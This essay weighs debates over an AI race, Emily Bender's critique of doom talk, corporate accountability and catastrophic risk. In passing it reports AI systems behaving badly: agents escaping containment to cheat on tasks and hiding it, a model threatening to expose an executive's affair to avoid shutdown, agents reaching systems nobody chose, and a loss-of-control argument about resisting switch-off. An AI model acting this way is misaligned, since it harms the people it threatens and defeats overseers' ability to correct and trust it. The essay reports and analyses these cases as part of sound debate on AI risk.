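When being first wins a lot, A does better by rushing whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. B reasons the same way, so both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. When being first wins little, A does better by being careful whatever B does. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B rushes. The firms choose differently because the prize is smaller, not because they have become kinder or wiser.

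Trust matters in a case between these. Suppose a firm that rushes alone gets 2.5 and the careful one gets 0. A then does best by matching B's choice. If A is unsure what B will do, being careful is the better choice here only if A thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will be careful. Graylin and the people who say China would never slow down disagree about a probability of this kind. Inspections that let each side check on the other could raise that probability.

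Beliefs about the prize matter as much as its actual size. If being first wins little but both firms believe it wins a lot, they rush and end up with 1 each. Bender's criticism of hype is most useful here, because people who persuade executives that the winner takes everything can produce the rush they describe. But firms can also make the opposite mistake. If being first does win a lot and A's managers dismiss the idea of a race, A stays careful, B rushes, and A gets nothing.

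The companies' behaviour in September 2026 looks somewhat like the first case in the table. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments around a slowdown by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. People who want to slow down together but won't do so alone presumably think that a rival who rushed would gain a lot. They could also have less noble motives, as the plaintiffs in the competition lawsuit against four of the companies allege.

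### Competition without a finish line

The obvious objection to "where is everybody going?" is that competitors don't need a destination. Two bakeries on the same street compete for customers every day without a finish line. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War. Each wanted more than the other, and no number of battleships would have made either one the winner. The lack of a finish line therefore doesn't rule out an arms race in AI.

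AI companies compete for customers and chips. Armies want AI for finding targets and breaking into computers, and an army with worse software than its enemy is at a disadvantage even if nobody has defined superintelligence. Bauschard doubts much of the case for racing, but he agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. He wants democracies to keep enough technological and military strength to deter an attack.

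This objection shows that there is a race in some sense, but it doesn't support the slogan that whoever wins, wins. In a race with a finish and one prize, a runner can lose everything through a short delay, so almost any risk may seem worth taking. If the competition continues, a delayed competitor loses roughly what it would have earned in that time. For example, OpenAI delayed Astra to strengthen its protections, and the company's president still announced the AGI era at the launch.

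Having enough strength to deter an attack is also a different goal from overwhelming superiority, and it may call for different policies. A country can deter an attack without being ahead on every test. If it seeks overwhelming superiority, it has to consider how its rival will respond, which is another of Bauschard's questions. The American and Chinese governments are also talking as well as competing. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days after the UN speech, and Liu and Widder wrote in November that the two countries' dialogue on AI would probably continue at a summit in Shenzhen.

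Competition can even encourage companies to take more care. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as secondary. If buyers and governments start to prefer systems they can trust, a company might compete by being safer, provided those buyers and governments can tell which systems are safe.

### Opposing the race for other reasons

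Many people who take catastrophic risk seriously also want to end the race, and some of them criticized talk of a race long before the summits of 2026. Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in 2018, a year after Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world. They argued that race rhetoric can do damage even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to see foreign researchers as enemies and makes it harder to discuss openly how to use AI well. If a race does start, they warned, competitors have reasons to skimp on safety, and the tension could contribute to a war. A winner might also gain too much power over everyone else.

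Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed that AI researchers stop using the language of races and present AI as a shared project that can benefit all countries. Like Bender, they paid attention to wording, but they thought that a race could happen and that somebody could win it. They argued mainly by reasoning and historical comparison. It is still unclear how often talk of a race has caused one, and the effect of humanlike wording on blame is also unclear.

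Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, wants the United States and China to make safety a shared priority, and cites Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI guardrails. Bauschard makes a related point about Amodei, who fears both a Chinese lead and AI that escapes human control. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies and economies. *AI 2027* can also be read as a warning, since it calls the ending in which everyone dies "Race".

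The AI Now Institute argues that such warnings backfire, because describing AI as all-powerful strengthens the case for keeping it from China, and so for an arms race. Amodei's position partly supports this, but Hyams starts from the same fears and reaches the opposite conclusion. Someone who believes AI is extremely dangerous may want to have it first or want nobody to have it, depending largely on whether they think the winner could control it.

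Bender disagrees with both conclusions. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from a panel on AI's threat to humanity that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Max Tegmark told the panel that 95% of Americans opposed an "uncontrolled race" to superintelligence, and Hanna asked what polling he meant. Tegmark opposes the race because he fears superintelligence, but when another panellist predicted it within 20 years, Bender said she thought it was "never gonna happen".

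Sanders suggested a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Bender objected that governments made promises about their own actions in those treaties, whereas an AI treaty would require them to promise to regulate companies. The difference is real, but governments have promised to regulate companies before. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit ozone-damaging chemicals made by private companies, and inspectors visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty might fail for other reasons, for example because it is hard to check what runs inside a data centre. Tegmark and Bender could both oppose a law meant to speed up AI development but would want the government to do very different things next.

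## Whether her argument depends on AI being weak

Bender and Tegmark want different things from government largely because they disagree about what AI will be able to do. If Bender is wrong that superintelligence will never arrive, some of her other claims fail too, but her claim about corporate accountability does not.

### Warnings as advertising

Bender argues that a company advertises its product when it warns that the product might destroy humanity, because only something very powerful could do that. She also thinks the warnings draw attention away from harm the companies are already doing. In the BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, which Tech Policy Lab excerpted in May 2026, she summed up the companies' message as "look over here" and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation".

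Bender returned to the subject nine days after Coxon quit Anthropic, when Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for people the news had frightened. They wrote that policymakers who should know better were falling for "the narrative of Big Tech". Their first recommendation was *The AI Con*, in which Bender and Hanna call AI's doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". Besides the belief in inevitability that Bender described to KQED, they say both groups believe the technology will be autonomous and powerful, and will do good in the end if people handle it well. They call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent.

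That description fits an executive who warns of extinction while building the next model, but not people who campaign to stop superintelligence, since they would have no reason to campaign if they thought it was inevitable. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing, is one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, he said that the race was "not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it.

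Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can double as a pitch for the technology's power. A warning can serve that purpose and still be true.

So Bender also has to show that the companies lack good grounds for their warnings, which is hard for an outsider. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months ahead. The companies may know something their critics don't, or they may be taking advantage of critics' inability to check. Bender's word "unsubstantiated" is fair as long as outsiders can't examine the models.

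Fear is also an unusual way to sell a product. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. AI executives' warnings have already hurt them, since the groups suing to halt frontier development quote the warnings as evidence.

### What AI systems can do

By December 2026, AI systems could complete many software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they could prove new theorems.

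In SWE-bench, a programming test from late 2023, a system has to fix the code in a public software project based on a real problem report. The best score at launch was 2%. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, according to a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic that Hanna read out on the podcast.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In January 2026, people used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, to settle a question about factorials that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. A computer program checked every step of the proof. AI systems have since settled much more famous problems.

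Bender and Hanna objected to the SWE-bench figures. Hanna doubted that the test measures real programming work, and Bender said the test material might be in the training data, which the companies keep secret. Both objections are reasonable for a test built from public code. Bender's doesn't apply to the Erdős problem, because as far as mathematicians could tell, nobody had published a solution for the models to copy.

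Disputes over credit are a separate matter. The notes to the September episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 link to a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster about OpenAI "trying to take credit for his work". Saying "the AI proved it" can leave out the mathematicians involved, just as saying "the AI rejected your application" leaves out the bank. But even if OpenAI treated Buckmaster badly, that wouldn't be a reason to discount results he had no part in.

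Some of Bender's descriptions of language models now look wrong or misleading. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna say that chatbots rest on a "parlor trick" and can't perform the range of functions people claim for them. Bender says the trick works because readers supply the meaning. But a proof checker is a program that applies fixed rules of logic to each line, so fluent writing has no effect on it. It accepts only valid proofs and would reject one of her "paper shaped objects."

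Her description of agents has a similar problem. She said on a podcast that they are text extruders that people have hooked up to other software, producing "random actions taken in the world". Mentioning that people hooked them up is useful, because it makes clear that somebody decided to do it. But "random" is wrong, since agents can fix faults in programs and random changes almost never do.

Her phrase "synthetic text extruding machine" is still accurate in a narrow sense, because an LLM does produce text one token at a time. Her argument about meaning also still holds. A computer can check a formal proof by its form alone, so the octopus in her thought experiment might become an excellent mathematician and still not know what a bear is. But it no longer follows that a system without understanding can do only superficial work. People deciding whether to connect a model to a hospital's records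 need to know what it can do, and may never need to settle whether it understands.

### Accountability for stronger systems

The case for holding companies to account is that they control what they build and release and, unlike software, can explain those decisions and pay for damage. It includes no claim about how capable their systems are.

A firm that runs a nuclear reactor must answer for its faults, just as a kettle maker must answer for a faulty kettle. The reactor's power doesn't excuse its operator, and governments inspect reactors more closely because an accident could do much more damage.

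Stronger AI makes accountability more pressing for much the same reason. People also give a more capable agent longer tasks and check its work less often, so the company's decisions about training and access affect more of what happens. But those decisions are harder to judge afterwards, because a stronger system can surprise its makers in more ways, and the damage is more likely to exceed what the company can pay. Both problems are reasons to impose duties before release as well as liability afterwards, and in the extreme case of human extinction, no court would be left to hold the company liable.

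Bengio's proposals show that the claim about accountability doesn't depend on Bender's view of the technology. He thinks AI could escape human control, and he told the Security Council that companies "must be held accountable". He wants governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, and developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train before they train it. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that he called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. He meant legal guardrails, which would bind governments and companies.

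Bender distrusts this kind of agreement. When David Krueger, another researcher on Sanders's panel, warned about companies building autonomous agents, she conceded that he sounded as if he was holding them partly accountable. She called that part of the "insidiousness" of his argument, because she thought it led to policies about an imaginary danger. Her objection is therefore about whether the danger is real, which does depend on what AI systems can do.

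### Whether catastrophe is a distraction

A distraction takes attention away from something that deserves it more, so Bender needs to show both that warnings of catastrophe reduce attention to present harms and that present harms matter more.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the first part. They listed four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. For each, they asked whether it happens, whether such talk causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI had risen almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They noted that in 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed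 a bill on catastrophic risk. They concluded that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

They conclude that evidence of distraction is lacking, but allow that some may occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns on these risks. California's later laws still support their conclusion, since SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and AB 316, on ordinary liability, took effect on the same day.

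Experiments on individuals suggest the same thing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study in which Hoes and Gilardi had people read about existential risk from AI. The readers became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about current harms. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but it doesn't settle what happens in a legislature, where committees have limited time for hearings.

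The evidence about institutions is mixed. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour at his event but spent most of it on extinction, although he had built his career on labour issues. But when Sanders said the Senate had held no serious discussions of the existential threat, Bender replied that one of Chuck Schumer's nine AI forums had been entirely about it, so by her count the other eight were not. Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence for her, because its threshold for government action was too high to help with most of the harms on her list.

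Fear can also increase support for regulation of every kind. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

Experts don't divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern had only about twice the support expected by chance. Bender's readers would recognise two of those three as present harms.

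The second part of the distraction claim depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose an accident with AI could kill a million people, and a safety programme would cut the risk by a tenth. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000 each year, the programme saves an average of 100 lives a year. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, it saves 0.001. Spending the same money on preventing errors in hospital software might save 20 lives a year, so the safety programme is the better use of the money only in the first case. Nobody can tell which case is real without studying what AI systems can do.

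Bender is right to be suspicious of some of these calculations. On the podcast she mocked the figure of 10^58 future people that some writers use. If so many lives are at stake, almost any chance of extinction outweighs every present harm, and evidence hardly matters. But the case for preparing doesn't need such numbers, because a disaster that killed a million people would be bad enough to justify it.

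### The case for taking catastrophe seriously

Swoboda and colleagues describe two main ways AI might cause a catastrophe. The first is accidents or misuse. In 2022, researchers showed that a program for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. The program wasn't a chatbot, and nobody would have called it AGI, so Bender's doubts about superintelligence don't apply to this danger. In reply to Tegmark's remark that the smartest species ends up in charge of the zoo, she said there are "plenty of viruses and bacteria that can take us out". She was right that something can be deadly without being intelligent, and this applies to software too.

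The second is loss of control. The argument starts with how hard it is to tell a system exactly what you want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and found he couldn't eat. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better if nobody switches it off and it has more money and computing power. If AI also helps to build better AI, its abilities could grow quickly. People who then tried to correct a mistake might face resistance from a system much better at planning than they were.

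The last of these steps needs something close to superintelligence, which Bender rejects, but the first needs only a system that can find a way of meeting its instructions that nobody wanted. Bengio told the Security Council that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had altered their answers to hide it. He acknowledged that many people suspected a marketing stunt, but said many independent experts had validated the behaviour. If so, the evidence for the early steps is no longer "nonexistent", though it is still indirect evidence for extinction.

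Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Because he was leaving the company, his warnings are hard to explain as marketing for it. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer believed that. One reason was that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it all at once by exchanging parameters, which people can't do.

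Bengio had a motive to play down the danger. In an open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he admits to years of "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared. Hanna thinks such conversions reveal more about people immersed in AI research than about harms, and a sincere person can be wrong. Still, the letter makes it hard to attribute his warnings to a wish to sell AI.

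Some people inside the companies give similar reasons. Clark wrote in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, possibly including a system that could build its own successor. He based this on public evidence such as SWE-bench scores. Hanna called the number random, and Clark's evidence doesn't yield a precise percentage. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) trusts Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, to describe what people there think. But he rejects Coxon's warning of extinction within a few years, and says that constant attention to the end of the world has made real harms worse. Marcus therefore agrees with Bender about distraction, but doesn't share her low opinion of the case for preparing for serious risks.

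### Studying the machine as well as the company

A company's good intentions don't guarantee that its LLM will behave well. A drug company may want its new pill to be safe, but it still has to run trials, because the pill's effect on the liver doesn't depend on what the company wants.

Bender tends to dismiss research of this kind. Tegmark told Sanders's panel about an experiment in which a model learned from company emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and then threatened to expose him. Bender replied that Anthropic had done some "interactive fiction" with Claude and that the output was a sequence of tokens matching the story. She was right that the company and the executive were invented. But if someone connects the same model to a real email account, the same tokens can become a real threat to a real person. The researchers designed the situation to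 provoke the threat, so the experiment doesn't show how often that would happen, but it gives a developer a reason to test further before giving the model access to email.

Nathalie Maréchal, the guest on that episode, observed that nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if they had agency, because people decide how many to make and when to use them. The comparison supports Bender on accountability, but it doesn't fit how AI agents behave. Unlike a bomb, which people aim, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without anyone selecting it.

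UW News interviewed University of Washington researchers in September 2026, and they disagreed about how much of the danger comes from the systems themselves. Franziska Roesner blamed missing safeguards and audits. She said the results were "unsurprising to security experts" and that others were sensationalising them as AI risk. Noah Smith thought the break-ins might show an important new capability without showing the broader risk that people inferred from them. Chirag Shah partly agreed with Gebru about distraction and also agreed with Hinton about security threats, and he saw no contradiction between the two. He worried that people might not have time to react to an attack or reverse the damage.

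Roesner's diagnosis resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI becomes dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or malicious, so society can deal with those failings and needn't devote much to scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that almost any technological disaster involves a human failing if one traces its causes back far enough, so the argument isn't very informative until somebody identifies which failings matter. That may require studying how a very capable system could go wrong, because an auditor who has never considered that an agent might hide its cheating won't look for hidden cheating.

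Bender could accept all this without giving up her claim about accountability. Regulators can require companies to run the tests and publish the results, as they do with drug trials. But she would have to stop treating research on dangerous behaviour as part of the sales pitch, and she hasn't. The notes to the 16 November episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast include a complaint that leading Democrats are growing closer to "'AI safety' grifters".

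### When criticism helps the industry

Bender says that talk of catastrophe serves the companies. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar charge against much of the criticism of AI. It compares the public debate to a magic trick that distracts the audience while a small network of executives, investors and politicians gains control of chips, data centres, energy and money.

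They describe five "decoys" that keep critics occupied. These are arguing about what AI is, assuming it is inevitable, debating how many jobs it will disrupt, trying to make particular products safe, and asking for regulation that large companies then help to write. Companies create some on purpose, but well-meaning critics create others. In 2023, for example, researchers and charities had to present their work as relevant to AI to get funding, even when they were criticising AI.

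Vertesi and colleagues agree with Bender about safety and inevitability, and cite her book with Hanna on the latter. The first decoy is more awkward for her, because she has spent years arguing about what language models are and whether they understand anything. Vertesi and colleagues cite the parrots paper where they say examining the technical details hasn't settled such questions. They think this argument keeps everyone talking about AI while the money continues to flow. They expect the industry's power to last "whether or not AGI appears", so their case for accountability doesn't depend on AI being weak either.

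They also think that holding individual companies to account is too narrow. A chief executive depends on investors and a board, and a company can move work or data to another country when a regulator starts to scrutinise it. They prefer measures aimed at the whole network, such as higher taxes on capital gains and stronger competition law. They contrast the EU's AI Act, which regulates products, with its Digital Markets Act, which limits how dominant firms can treat other businesses.

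The weakness of their argument is that almost any response to AI can count as helping the industry. In their account, even attention to biased algorithms and suicides involving chatbots, which they call morally urgent, ends up helping the industry. They don't measure whether any of this criticism increased investment or weakened a law, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against their argument. Some of the work they call a decoy also produces evidence that their remedies would need. A competition authority that wanted to break up an AI company would have to define the market, name the company and show what it had done.
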